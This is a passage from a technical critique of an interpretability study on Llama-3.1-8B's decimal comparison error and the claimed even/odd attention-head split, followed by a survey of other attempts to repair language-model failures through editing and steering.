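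These accuracy figures don't show how many right answers the steering made wrong. The net gain of 131 questions on BoolQ could, for example, come from 200 corrections and 69 new mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that different tasks rely on almost entirely different dimensions, which makes damage to other tasks less likely. But this is still worth checking directly, because features that looked separate had side effects in the steering experiments by Mueller, Lee and colleagues.

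### When the right scope is enough

Sandoval concludes from the successful transplant that repair is difficult because interventions are imprecise rather than because the behaviours are entangled. That is right when a component has separable parts, as the head that Feng and colleagues studied seems to. It can also be right when several neurons together distinguish cases that a single neuron can't.

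It is wrong when the overlap lies in the representations themselves. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied this in image generators, where the aim was to erase a concept such as "horse" and keep related ones such as "donkey". They define κ as the share of the target concept's region of activations that also belongs to other concepts, and prove a lower limit on the damage:

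damage ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here damage is the average distance by which the edit moves activations for other concepts, ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and L measures how sharply the images respond to changes in the activations. If L is 2 and the erasure is complete (ε = 0), the damage must be at least 0.405 for "horse", which has an estimated κ of 0.81, and at least 0.135 for "castle", which has an estimated κ of 0.27.

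None of the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues tested both erased concepts thoroughly and preserved their neighbours well. STEREO, one of the most thorough, scored 31.96 for preserving the neighbours of "castle" but only 1.81 for those of "dog", which has a κ of 0.89. A gentler method, SEOT, averaged 85.1 on the same measure, but prompts that hinted at an erased concept brought it back 24.5% of the time. STEREO's low score even for "castle" suggests that some of its damage comes from imprecision. A more precise method could avoid that damage, but the lower limit on damage would remain.

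The theorem assumes that erasing horses requires moving every activation in the horse region, including those shared with donkeys. It would not apply to an edit that used other information to leave donkey prompts alone. Similarly, when one direction carries both the faulty and the correct behaviour, a repair can spare the correct behaviour if it can use a signal that distinguishes the two cases.

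Llama probably has such a signal for the 9.11 error, since it gives different answers in different formats. A researcher could test whether a fixed repair can use it by taking the difference between layer 10's attention outputs in aligned simple and Q&A prompts and averaging it over many pairs of decimals. Adding this average to the layer's attention output on new prompts in both formats would show how many errors it corrects and how many right answers it breaks. The test should include questions about verses, dates and software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8.

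The researcher would then repeat the test with a single direction, one head, eight heads and the whole submodule, each at several strengths. If one size corrects more errors than the others for the same amount of damage, Sandoval is right that scope was the obstacle. If every size does equal damage for the same number of corrections, changing the scope won't help, and the researcher will have to use a signal from another part of the network or accept the damage.

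## Even and odd heads: real substructure, coincidence or a fault in the experiment

Software numbers the heads of layer 10 from 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that the sixteen even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison and the sixteen odd-numbered heads do something else, and suggests that "transformers may systematically organize computation by head index". NYU Tandon repeats the division as an established finding. The division matters to the wider argument as the main example of structure hidden inside a component that seemed impossible to disentangle.

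The split could be real, in which case only the sixteen even-numbered heads in layer 10 would help with the comparison. The same sixteen should then matter for other pairs of decimals, and a mixed set of heads should work only if it includes at least eight even ones.

It could also be a coincidence. The heads might differ in strength for reasons unrelated to their numbers, and the sets that Sandoval tested might just happen to fall on either side of the threshold. In that case, testing more sets should reveal some odd or mixed sets that work and some even sets that fail.

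The experiment could also be at fault if its code treats even and odd head numbers differently, regardless of which heads they label. The pattern would then be perfectly repeatable, but if a researcher renumbered the heads, it would stay with the even numbers.

### A head's number is only a label

A layer's attention output is a sum over its heads, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write it as:

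attention(X) = Σ_i softmax(X W_Q,i (X W_K,i)ᵀ / √d) X W_V,i W_O,i

X holds the vectors at all token positions, and d is the number of dimensions in a head. W_Q,i, W_K,i, W_V,i and W_O,i are the query, key, value and output matrices of head i. Swapping all four matrices of one head with those of another only changes the order of two terms in the sum, so the output stays the same for every input.

The exchange has to involve whole heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a layer with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates, 39,168 mix coordinates between the heads, which generally changes what the layer computes. The other 1,152 only reorder coordinates within a head, exchange the two heads completely, or both.

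Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads (Wessel 2026, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*), so every four query heads share one set of keys and values. This further restricts how the heads can be renumbered. Heads in such models can trade places only within their sharing group (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues 2026, *LEMON*), although whole groups can also trade places if their keys and values move with them. There are therefore 24⁸ × 8!, or about 4.4 quadrillion, ways to renumber the heads of layer 10 without changing the model's answers, apart from rounding.

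Training doesn't favour even numbers either:

1. Before training, software fills every head's weights with random values from the same distribution. Any starting point is therefore exactly as likely as a copy of it in which heads 6 and 7 have traded places.
2. The two versions compute the same function, so they make the same errors on the same training text, and each head receives the same updates in both.
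3. At the end of training, they are still the same model with two labels exchanged.

Whatever a head learns to do, it was equally likely to learn it as head 6 or as head 7.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified attention layer whose training can be described with exact equations. The heads all move towards the average signal at first, and only later diverge to pick up different parts of it. Under idealised training, heads that start aligned in the same way stay that way. Specialisation can therefore come only from the random starting weights or from randomness in the updates, and neither depends on a head's number.

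### How unlikely an exact split is

Suppose that sixteen heads in layer 10 really do help with the comparison. The sharing groups are heads 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on, and each contains two even and two odd numbers. For the helpful heads to be exactly the even ones, every group must have two of them, in the two even places. There are six equally likely ways to place two heads among four numbers, so this has a chance of 1/6 in each group and 1/6⁸ in all eight. An all-odd set would have been just as striking, which doubles the chance:

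2 / 6⁸ = 2 / 1,679,616 ≈ 1 / 840,000

This is an upper limit. If even one group contains more or fewer than two helpful heads, an exact split by parity is impossible.

Other patterns would also have attracted attention, such as the first two heads of every group or the outer two. Six possible patterns pick the same two heads in every group, and the chance of getting one of these six is at most 1 in 280,000. Even if we allow for a hundred patterns with two heads per group, and 32 layers in which one could appear, the chance is at most about 1 in 525.

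*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) rightly argues that researchers should allow for patterns that nobody reported. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. Even after a generous correction, though, an exact split between even and odd heads is very unlikely to arise by chance.

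A split between whole groups would be much easier to believe than a split by parity, which divides every group. Heads in the same group share keys and values, so they might well do related work. If four complete groups out of the eight did the comparing, and any four were equally likely, the chance that they would be the first four or the last four is 2/70, or 1 in 35.

The 1 in 840,000 figure applies only if all sixteen even heads contribute and no odd head does. Someone who tested few sets could mistake a much looser pattern for an exact one. For example, if only four heads matter, each in a different group, and any one of them is enough, there is a one in eight chance that all four have the same parity. If all four are even, every odd set will fail, and a random set of eight even heads will work 96% of the time. A researcher who tried twenty such sets would have almost a 50% chance of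 seeing them all work.

However, 93% of sets of seven even heads would also work, whereas Sandoval reports that every set of seven fails. If any eight of these heads work but no seven do, their effects must be nearly equal. Coincidence can therefore easily explain the parity pattern, but not both the pattern and the threshold.

### Models in which the number matters

In some models, a head's number affects how it works. BLOOM, a family of open language models, uses ALiBi, a method that reduces a head's attention to a token in proportion to the token's distance. For head h of H, the reduction per token of distance is 2^(−8(h+1)/H). In a model with 16 heads per layer, this is 0.707 for head 0 and 0.0039 for head 15.

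In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) found that 31% to 44% of heads in four BLOOM models give most of their attention to the first token. These heads are concentrated in numbers 9 to 15 in the models with 16 heads per layer, and in roughly 20 to 30 in those with 32. The argument from symmetry fails for BLOOM because heads with different numbers follow different formulas from the start. But the formula changes gradually from one head to the next, so the affected heads form a continuous band rather than an alternating pattern.

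Llama encodes position the same way in every head, and nothing in its design treats even and odd heads differently. So if the parity effect is repeatable, the first thing to suspect is the experiment's code, which has to select heads by number.

A programming mistake could be enough to produce the difference between even and odd heads. Attention arrays have one axis for heads and another for token positions, and the order of these axes can differ between attention patterns and attention outputs. Code that takes every second entry along the wrong axis would select even token positions instead of even heads. In the simple prompt, the "8" of 9.8 is at position 8 and the "11" of 9.11 is at position 13, so the even and odd selections would transplant quite different information. This is only an illustration, and it doesn't explain why eight heads are needed.

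Shared keys and values are another possible source of mistakes. Wessel used TransformerLens, a library that gives every query head its own copy of the shared matrices, so the same head numbers work throughout. Code that doesn't do this has to match 32 query heads to 8 sets of keys and values.

### Specialised heads in Llama-3.1-8B

The argument about labels doesn't imply that all heads have the same function. Wessel studied how models continue patterns of arbitrary words, such as ABA or ABB, after seeing examples. Some heads turn the words into variables, others predict which variable comes next, and a third kind retrieves the corresponding word. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most important heads stayed largely the same as the number of examples rose from one to ten. Three of the top five heads of the first kind remained in the top five, as did four of the top five for each of the other two kinds.

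Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, studied prompts that contradict a fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can continue with "Google" or "Apple". The heads of Llama-3.1-8B were much less specialised on this task than those of two older models. Head 20 in layer 27 strongly promoted the false answer from the prompt, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads.

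The two heads that most favoured the true answer were head 15 in layer 28 and head 14 in layer 31. Sandoval speculates that even-numbered heads specialise in factual as well as numerical content, but head 15 is odd-numbered. Two heads are far too few to settle the question.

Sixteen interchangeable heads would be unusual. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained many small models of up to 12 layers for *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* and found that heads in the middle layers differed most from others in the same layer. They found more overlap in the earliest layers, but layer 10 of 32 is well past those. Results from such small models may not carry over to Llama.

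Sandoval's own measurements of attention don't follow parity either. In layer 10, 19 of the 32 heads (59%) show what Sandoval calls bug-fixing patterns. Only 16 heads are even, so at least three of the 19 must be odd. The head whose attention differs most between the correct and failing formats, head 27, is also odd.

Sandoval also offers correlations as evidence for the split. The activity of even heads correlates with five numerical autoencoder features at an average of 0.89, and that of odd heads with three format features at 0.86. But Sandoval doesn't specify how many prompts were used or how the features were chosen from the dictionary of 32,768. With ten prompts, about nine features in the dictionary would reach 0.89 by chance even if all of them were pure noise. Correlations for the same features on new prompts would be much more informative.

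### How many observations there are

For the successful transplant, Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs and a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. That interval is valid only if the runs are independent. But Sandoval used greedy decoding, a batch size of one and fixed random seeds, so the model repeated the same calculation 1,000 times, which amounts to a single observation. One success in one trial gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%.

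The same problem affects the 50 runs for each set of heads and the claim of more than 99.9% power to detect a 1% failure rate. Repeating a deterministic calculation can show whether the hardware or software is unstable, but not whether the transplant works on other questions. If identical chat prompts really did fail only 95% of the time, tiny rounding differences must have changed the answer, which would mean two tokens had almost equal scores.

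Other pairs of decimals could have provided independent observations, and Sandoval tested five pairs in all:

| Pair | Simple format | Q&A format | Result of the transplant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Corrected |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to correct |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to correct |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to correct |
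| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Not corrected |

The error appeared on two pairs, and the transplant corrected one of them. Sandoval's success rate of 80%, or four pairs out of five, must therefore count the three pairs without an error as successes. The failure on 10.9 and 10.11 is hard to interpret, because the donor run may not have contained a right answer to copy. This leaves one clean test, on the pair that Sandoval used to develop the method.

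The number of head sets tested is equally uncertain. Sandoval gives a total computing time of four to five hours on one A100 graphics processor, far too little for the more than 6.5 million runs needed to test every set 50 times. Llama's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and an A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second. The processor has to read all the weights for each new token, so at a batch size of one, a token takes at least 8 milliseconds. Generating one token per run would take about 15 hours, and generating the 50 tokens that Sandoval allowed would take a month.

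Testing each set once would have been just as informative and much more practical. With answers of about ten tokens, the 131,070 runs would take around three hours. But Sandoval describes 50 trials per set. If the forward and reverse transplants accounted for 2,000 of the roughly 3,000 trials reported, about 1,000 were left for the heads, enough for only 20 sets with 50 trials each.

Sandoval's conflicting statements about single heads and smaller sets may come from different stages of the study. The introduction presents all 32 heads as necessary and may be left over from an earlier draft, since Sandoval says the smaller sets were tested to understand "why all 32 heads appeared necessary". If smaller sets failed at first and worked later, a change in the code could be the reason, and comparing versions of the code would show what changed.

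An effect can be real even if its write-up contains errors. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced a study that was supposed to use only prompts the model completes correctly, but GPT-2 small completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly. After they filtered the prompts properly, the main findings largely held up. The parity result needs the same kind of rerun.

### Renumber the heads and run the same code

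The most direct test exploits the fact that a head's number is only a label. It needs no training:

1. In layer 10, exchange heads 0 and 1, heads 2 and 3, and so on up to heads 30 and 31. Neighbours in each pair share keys and values, so only their query and output weights have to move.
2. Run the altered model on several prompts without any transplant and check that its logits match the original's, apart from rounding.
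3. Run Sandoval's script again without changing it.

Every head that was even-numbered is now odd-numbered. If the original result reflects what the heads do, the odd-numbered sets will correct the answer and the even-numbered sets will fail. If the even-numbered sets still correct the answer, the result comes from the code.

Randomly renumbering the heads within each group would add a useful check, because it removes any systematic connection between parity and function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar control, running the analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism in question, such as one with random weights. If the script still reports a clean parity split after several random renumberings, it would probably report one for any model.

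Renumbering can't distinguish a real group of sixteen heads from a coincidence, since the effect moves with the heads in both cases. Telling them apart requires testing sets that mix even and odd heads. Of the 10,518,300 ways to choose eight heads from 32, only 25,740 (about 0.25%) are all even or all odd, and Sandoval tested only sets of this kind.

A thousand random sets of eight heads would be enough to estimate how much each of the 32 heads shifts the logit difference, if their effects are roughly additive. If the split is real, the sixteen even heads would have similar positive effects and the odd heads would have none. If it is a coincidence, the effects would vary widely and wouldn't depend on whether a head is even or odd.

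Random sets of heads also provide a matched control. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models detect arithmetic errors, found heads that seem to check whether the numbers in a solution agree. It then compared the effect of patching these heads with the effect of patching six randomly chosen ones.

### Where the right answer comes from

Even if the sixteen heads are a real substructure, they may not compare the numbers. Both of Sandoval's prompts ask about 9.8 and 9.11, so the transplant might let the model compare them properly, or it might just copy the answer from the correct run. It could also copy a verdict such as "the first number is bigger", which would look like a correction too because Sandoval's question puts the right answer first.

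Donors with different numbers can separate these possibilities. The recipient stays the same, asking about 9.8 and 9.11 in the Q&A format, and only the donor changes:

| Donor | Comparison restored | Verdict imported | Number imported | Comparison disrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 7.6 or 7.13 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 7.13 or 7.6 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
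| Unrelated statement | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.8 |

The last column covers transplants that work only by disturbing the faulty computation, in which case any donor would work. The new number pairs have as many tokens as the old ones, and adding "Q:" to the donor would line up the positions. The researcher should first check that Llama answers each donor question correctly, then also try donors that give the wrong answer or have their words in random order. Neither kind should correct the error if the transplant depends on a correct comparison.

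Wessel used such controls in Gemma 2 2B. He gave the model two words without any examples and copied in the outputs of 16 heads from donor runs that contained ten examples. The model continued the same two words with the first word when the donor run followed the ABA rule, and with the second when it followed ABB. For ABA, patching these heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads left it below 1%.

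Wessel also used donors that followed the same rule with entirely different words. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the heads that work out the next variable gave 83% accuracy on ABA whether the donor used the same words or different ones. The heads therefore supplied an abstract rule rather than a particular word. A similar result for the 9.11 error would make it much more likely that the transplant carries something general about comparison.

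The patch could plausibly also import a verdict from the donor. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base represents the difference between two numbers, and the difference between their units, as directions. Changing these directions steered the model's comparisons of lengths more reliably than changing the representations of the individual quantities. If layer 10's output contains such a difference, patching in the output from the donor that asks about "7.13 or 7.6" should make the model answer 9.11.

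The failing run may already contain the right comparison. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55.1% of the time, close to chance, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activations identified the larger number 94.8% of the time. Such a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model compares the numbers this way.

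A researcher could train a probe on many pairs of decimals and apply it to the failing Q&A prompt. If the probe identifies 9.8 as larger before any transplant, the even heads may only help the model use a comparison made elsewhere. In that case, Sandoval would be wrong to describe them as the machinery for numerical comparison, even if all sixteen were necessary.

### More numbers and other models

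Yuchi and colleagues also report that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This fits Sandoval's finding that most decimal pairs caused no error, so a researcher may have to search for failures before testing repairs. There are 3,240 pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, in which both numbers have the same integer part from 1 to 9, the larger has one decimal place and the smaller has two. Asking about each pair in both orders gives 6,480 questions.

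Reversing the order of the numbers is important because the larger one comes first in four of Sandoval's five pairs. Yuchi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. An intervention that shifts such a preference can correct one order and break the other. If the transplant corrected every one of 59 randomly chosen failures, a researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that it works on more than 95% of failures of this kind.

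Success with other models would need careful interpretation. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B also makes the error, but the instruction-tuned version was fine-tuned from its weights and so inherits its head numbers. Finding the same heads in both would help confirm that those heads matter, but would not show that their parity does.

Head numbers don't correspond across independently trained models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared heads in the same positions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, using an attention measure associated with false statements. The correlation was 0.04. Bali and colleagues therefore matched heads across retrained models by searching the whole layer for the most similar attention pattern. Even the best matches had an average similarity of about 0.70 in layer 5 of an eight-layer model, compared with 1.0 in layer 1.

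If the same script found that even heads also correct number comparisons in Mistral or Qwen, that would be a strong sign of a fault in the code rather than confirmation of Sandoval's general claim. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to develop the same function in their even-numbered heads.

| Test | Real group of even heads | Coincidence | Fault tied to head numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
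| Exchange neighbouring heads' numbers | Odd sets now work | Odd sets now work | Even sets still work |
| Four even and four odd heads | All sets fail | Some sets work | Depends on the fault |
| Effect of each head on the logit difference | Similar for all even heads, none for odd | Varied, with no link to parity | Stays with the number after renumbering |
| Donor with different numbers | 9.8 if the heads restore the comparison | Depends on what the heads carry | May correct the answer regardless |
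| Shuffled or wrong donor | No correction | No correction | May correct the answer regardless |
| Many number pairs in both orders | Same sixteen heads each time | Split changes or disappears | Even heads each time |
| Independently trained models | No shared parity pattern | No shared parity pattern | Parity pattern again |

Anyone running these tests should publish the number pairs, head sets, scoring rule and expected results beforehand. Otherwise, with 32 heads and many possible patterns, it would be easy to find a new regularity after the even heads had failed and report it as a refinement of the original claim. Renumbering the heads should come first because it takes only minutes. If the effect stays with the even numbers, the other tests would measure the same fault until someone corrected the code.

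## Repairs of other failures at different sizes

Researchers have tried to correct many other failures in language models by changing anything from one neuron to every layer. If size decided success, as Sandoval concludes, one size should work best across these attempts, or at least across attempts on the same model. To count as a repair, an intervention must also work on unseen cases, preserve answers that were already right, and not rely on copying from a correct run.

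### Editing away from where a fact is located

Work on model editing has often assumed that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They first located 652 facts with a form of activation patching. For each fact, they added random noise to the embeddings of its subject, which made the right answer much less likely. Then they restored the original MLP activations in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

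Next, they edited one MLP matrix to make the model output a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. On average, editing layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. Every other layer they tested except the last achieved more than 96%, including layers far from where patching had located many of the facts. At layer 6, the correlation between how strongly patching located a fact there and how well the edit worked was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%.

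Most of that 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's failure, since the averages at other layers were high. Such high scores also leave little for patching to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases, or on similar subjects that should have stayed the same. Editing five layers instead of one didn't make patching a better guide either. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

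Layer 10 may likewise be a good place to correct the 9.11 error without being its source. The comparison is limited because Hase and colleagues used short factual prompts and two older models, and they mostly inserted errors rather than correcting them.

The quality of an edit can matter more than its location or size. Wang and Veitch tried to make the model Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by editing 16 of its 1,024 heads, which they chose by training classifiers to recognise truthful answers from each head's output. When they steered the heads with a standard vector, the average difference between truthful and untruthful answers, the chosen heads did much better than random sets of 16. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set, the random sets often did just as well. Editing a single head could also be enough, since five of 24 heads drawn at random each matched an edit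 optimised across all the heads.

Sandoval tried only one edit per head, using the activation from the donor run. Another vector might have worked better, so a single head that seems to do nothing may have received a poor edit.

### One wrong sign in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* compares interventions of several sizes within the same models. It studies an error similar to the 9.11 one, in that a single token determines the result of a calculation. While computing the determinant of a 4×4 matrix or integrating by parts, a model writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, and does the rest correctly. In one case, this error led Qwen-2.5-72B to answer 323 instead of 83.

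The researchers collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models. They replayed each solution up to the sign in question, intervened there, and measured how far the model's original sign led the other sign. For heads, they removed the whole output or replaced it with an average. For MLP layers, they removed only the part of the output that favours one sign over the other. The table gives the average reduction, in logits, of the wrong sign's lead on determinants.

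| What the researchers removed | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Mistral-Small-24B | Phi-4-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most effective single head | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Most effective single MLP layer | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Five chosen MLP layers | 4.25 | 2.52 | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Five random MLP layers | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.49 | 0.23 | 2.70 |

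Across both tasks, no single head lowered the lead by more than 0.46 logits on new cases, and that 0.46 drop, in Phi-4, disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, removing the contributions of five layers together had a much larger effect than removing those of any one of them. We would expect this if the layers are redundant, like the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. In Mistral-Small, removing the five layers' contributions made little difference on average, and in Phi-4, removing those of five random layers had a larger effect than removing those of the chosen ones.

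The researchers did no better when they intervened on a whole submodule. They zeroed all the attention heads in layer 77 of Qwen, which contains the head that seemed to contribute most to the wrong sign, and corrected none of 191 errors.

They had more success with a single direction. Take the vector that the model's output weights use to score "−", subtract the one for "+", adjust for the final normalisation and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction d. If h is a layer's output, the intervention replaces it with:

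h − α(h · d)d

At α = 1, this intervention removes the layer's contribution along d. At α = 3, it reverses the contribution and doubles it. The researchers applied it to two late layers in each model, on errors where the model had written a minus. The share of new cases it flipped at α = 3 ranged from 4% in Phi-4 to 93% (13 of 14) in Llama on integration. Including the cases the researchers had used to design the test lowers the Llama figure to 81% (21 of 26).

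A random direction with the same strength, used as a matched control, flipped only one of 923 cases across all models and tasks. The intervention's size and location were the same in both tests, so the effect depends on the direction.

The researchers also committed to their predictions before scoring the new cases, and 23 of 29 were right. They predicted that Phi-4 would respond least, even though its errors were the most consistently located, with nearly all of them reaching their largest lead in the last quarter of the network.

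### Why Phi-4 hardly responds, and why flips are not repairs

About 15 of Phi-4's late MLP layers help write the sign, so an intervention on two of them leaves most of the signal in place. The wrong sign also starts with a median lead of 17.8 logits on determinants, making it more than 50 million times as likely as the right one. Replacing the contributions of the 15 most important layers with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. A combined intervention on MLP layers and heads lowered it by 6.70 but still did not flip any of the wrong signs.

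Subtracting enough of the direction in a single layer can flip some of Phi-4's answers. At α = 5, subtracting it in layer 37 lowered the lead by 5.6 logits and flipped none of 57 errors. At α = 12, it lowered the lead by 15.0 logits and flipped 12. But α = 12 gives the layer a contribution eleven times its natural size in the opposite direction, so these flips are weak evidence about how Phi-4 normally works.

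The researchers also suggest that layers that always push towards minus are easy to counteract, while layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen are not. Llama doesn't fit this account. It had the highest flip rate on integration even though one of its two targeted layers is a clear amplifier. A large lead doesn't prevent a flip on its own either, because Llama's averaged 14.6 logits on new integration errors. The intervention probably worked on Llama because a few of its layers have unusually strong effects, up to 3.46 logits each.

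Even the successful flips aren't repairs, because the intervention also breaks correct minuses. On determinants, subtracting the same direction in Llama broke 131 of 138 correct minuses (95%) and none of 72 correct pluses. In wrong solutions, it flipped 42 signs, correcting 33 and making nine correct signs wrong. The direction represents minus signs in general, not only wrong ones, so removing it affects correct and wrong minuses alike. This is the form of the surgeon's dilemma in which the faulty and correct behaviour share one direction.

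The method needs no correct run, because the direction comes from the model's own weights. But in most tests the researchers scored only the sign, and a corrected sign is useful only if the model then finishes the calculation correctly.

### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real repair with permanent weight edits. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when they produce a long factual list. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model listed 47 mostly correct names and then wrote "Volans" for all the others.

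The researchers searched for small edits that stopped these loops, then tested the edits on new random seeds and six new prompts. They compared each one with five random edits that changed the same number of units in the same layers in the same way. "Thinking" in the table means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Permanent edit | Loops in 96 new answers | Comparison with random edits |
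| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2B | Two neurons, layers 10 and 12 | 6 before, 1 after | Better without thinking, no clear difference with it |
| E4B | Three neurons, layer 18 | 18 before, 2 after | Better in both modes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons, layer 36 | 13 before, 3 after | Better with thinking, too few loops to tell without it |
| 26B | Three experts, layers 21 and 22 | 9 before, 6 after | No clear difference |

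Each layer of the 26B model, a mixture of experts, contains 128 alternative MLPs and sends each token through only some of them. Disabling three experts is therefore a much coarser change than zeroing three neurons, yet it had the weakest effect.

In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. All of them occurred on four paraphrases of the original prompts, and the two prompts with new subjects caused none before or after the edits. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, the overall reduction remained statistically significant, but the reduction for each model alone did not. The edits work on new wordings of the same requests, but it is unknown whether they work on other tasks.

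The size of the edit explains little of the difference between models. The edit to the 31B model changed 1,062 neurons, more than 300 times as many as the edit to E4B, but didn't work better. The search wasn't exhaustive, so a much smaller number may be enough.

In E2B, the type of change mattered more than the number of neurons. Zeroing the three neurons in layer 10 that most promoted loops reduced the number of loops from 13 to 4 in the 128 answers used to design the edit. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13. But on new prompts and seeds, that edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4, removing five and causing three new ones. The version with a second neuron left one loop.

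The best layers to edit again differed from the ones the researchers had located. Zeroing E2B's layers one at a time suggested that layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the repeated token, but edits in layers 10 and 12 worked better. An earlier layer may influence whether the model enters a loop at all, while later layers only produce the next repetition. The locating method was also unstable. When the researchers repeated it on six recorded loops per model, the strongest layer never matched their original choice.

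The edits did little measurable damage on five standard tests, where scores changed by −0.86 to +2.03 percentage points. But the share of requested list items that E2B produced fell from 79.5% to 69.5%, and it finished fewer answers before reaching the length limit. With a higher length limit, the two larger models often replaced exact repetition with endless self-correction over facts they couldn't recall. Edits of this kind can't supply those facts.

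The E4B edit is the strongest candidate for a repair because it worked on new prompts, beat every random edit, left the lists about as complete as before and doesn't need a correct run. By comparison, retraining E4B on examples of good and bad continuations left the number of loops at 18.

Retraining did better in another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Reversing 100 neurons reduced repetitive answers from 181 to 104 out of 400, while brief retraining removed all of them. However, 113 of those 181 answers still reached the length limit after retraining. Longer training brought some of the repetition back and sharply reduced performance on six of seven other tests.

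### Steering heads or whole layers

*Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual steering method, which adds a vector to the residual stream at every layer, with a method that steers only a few dozen heads. The paper's method starts from a list of words connected with the behaviour, such as "stupid" and "hate" for toxic language. It selects the heads whose outputs it can best reconstruct from the vectors the model uses to score those words, then steers each head only along the matching directions.

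In eight of nine combinations of model and task, steering at most 5.1% of the heads worked better than steering every layer. Mistral-7B, for example, continued 63.0% of film reviews positively without steering, 25.4% with steering at every layer and 0.9% with steering in 41 heads.

Tallini and colleagues scaled up the changes to the selected heads so that their total length matched that of the usual method, then tuned the strength of each method on separate data, so the result doesn't show that a weaker push works better. Changing only the selected heads also tended to reduce fluency more. In the film-review example, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 6.8 to 11.6, compared with 6.9 for the usual method. Part of the advantage may therefore come from allowing more damage to fluency. On toxic language in Mistral-7B, however, perplexity was 8.2 with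 both methods, and changing the selected heads still produced fewer toxic answers, 2.0% against 6.0%.

Selecting the right heads accounted for most of the improvement. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 24.1% of answers were toxic without steering. Steering 44 selected heads reduced this to 2.6%, while steering all 960 in the same way reduced it to 8.0%. An older method that chose 44 heads with classifiers raised it to 33.2%. Tallini and colleagues explain that classifiers find heads in which a property is detectable, whereas their method finds heads that write it into the output. The comparison isn't exact because the older method used its own range of steering strengths.

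Neither size of intervention helped with flattery in Llama-8B. The model scored 80.9 out of 100 without steering, 82.5 with steering at every layer and 83.8 with steering in selected heads. All these methods used the difference between two averages, which apparently didn't capture the behaviour in this model.

Steering doesn't need a correct run for each new input, and it barely changed scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. But Tallini and colleagues didn't test whether the steered models could still express the behaviour when appropriate. The same uncertainty applies to steering one dimension of one head, as Feng and colleagues did.

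### Restoring whole attention outputs

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested the intervention most similar to Sandoval's attention transplant. They damaged Pythia-410M by randomly rotating the residual vectors in layers 8 to 15, which raised its prediction error from 4.107 to 7.715. Copying in attention outputs from an undamaged run lowered the error to 6.690, which reversed 28.4% of the increase.

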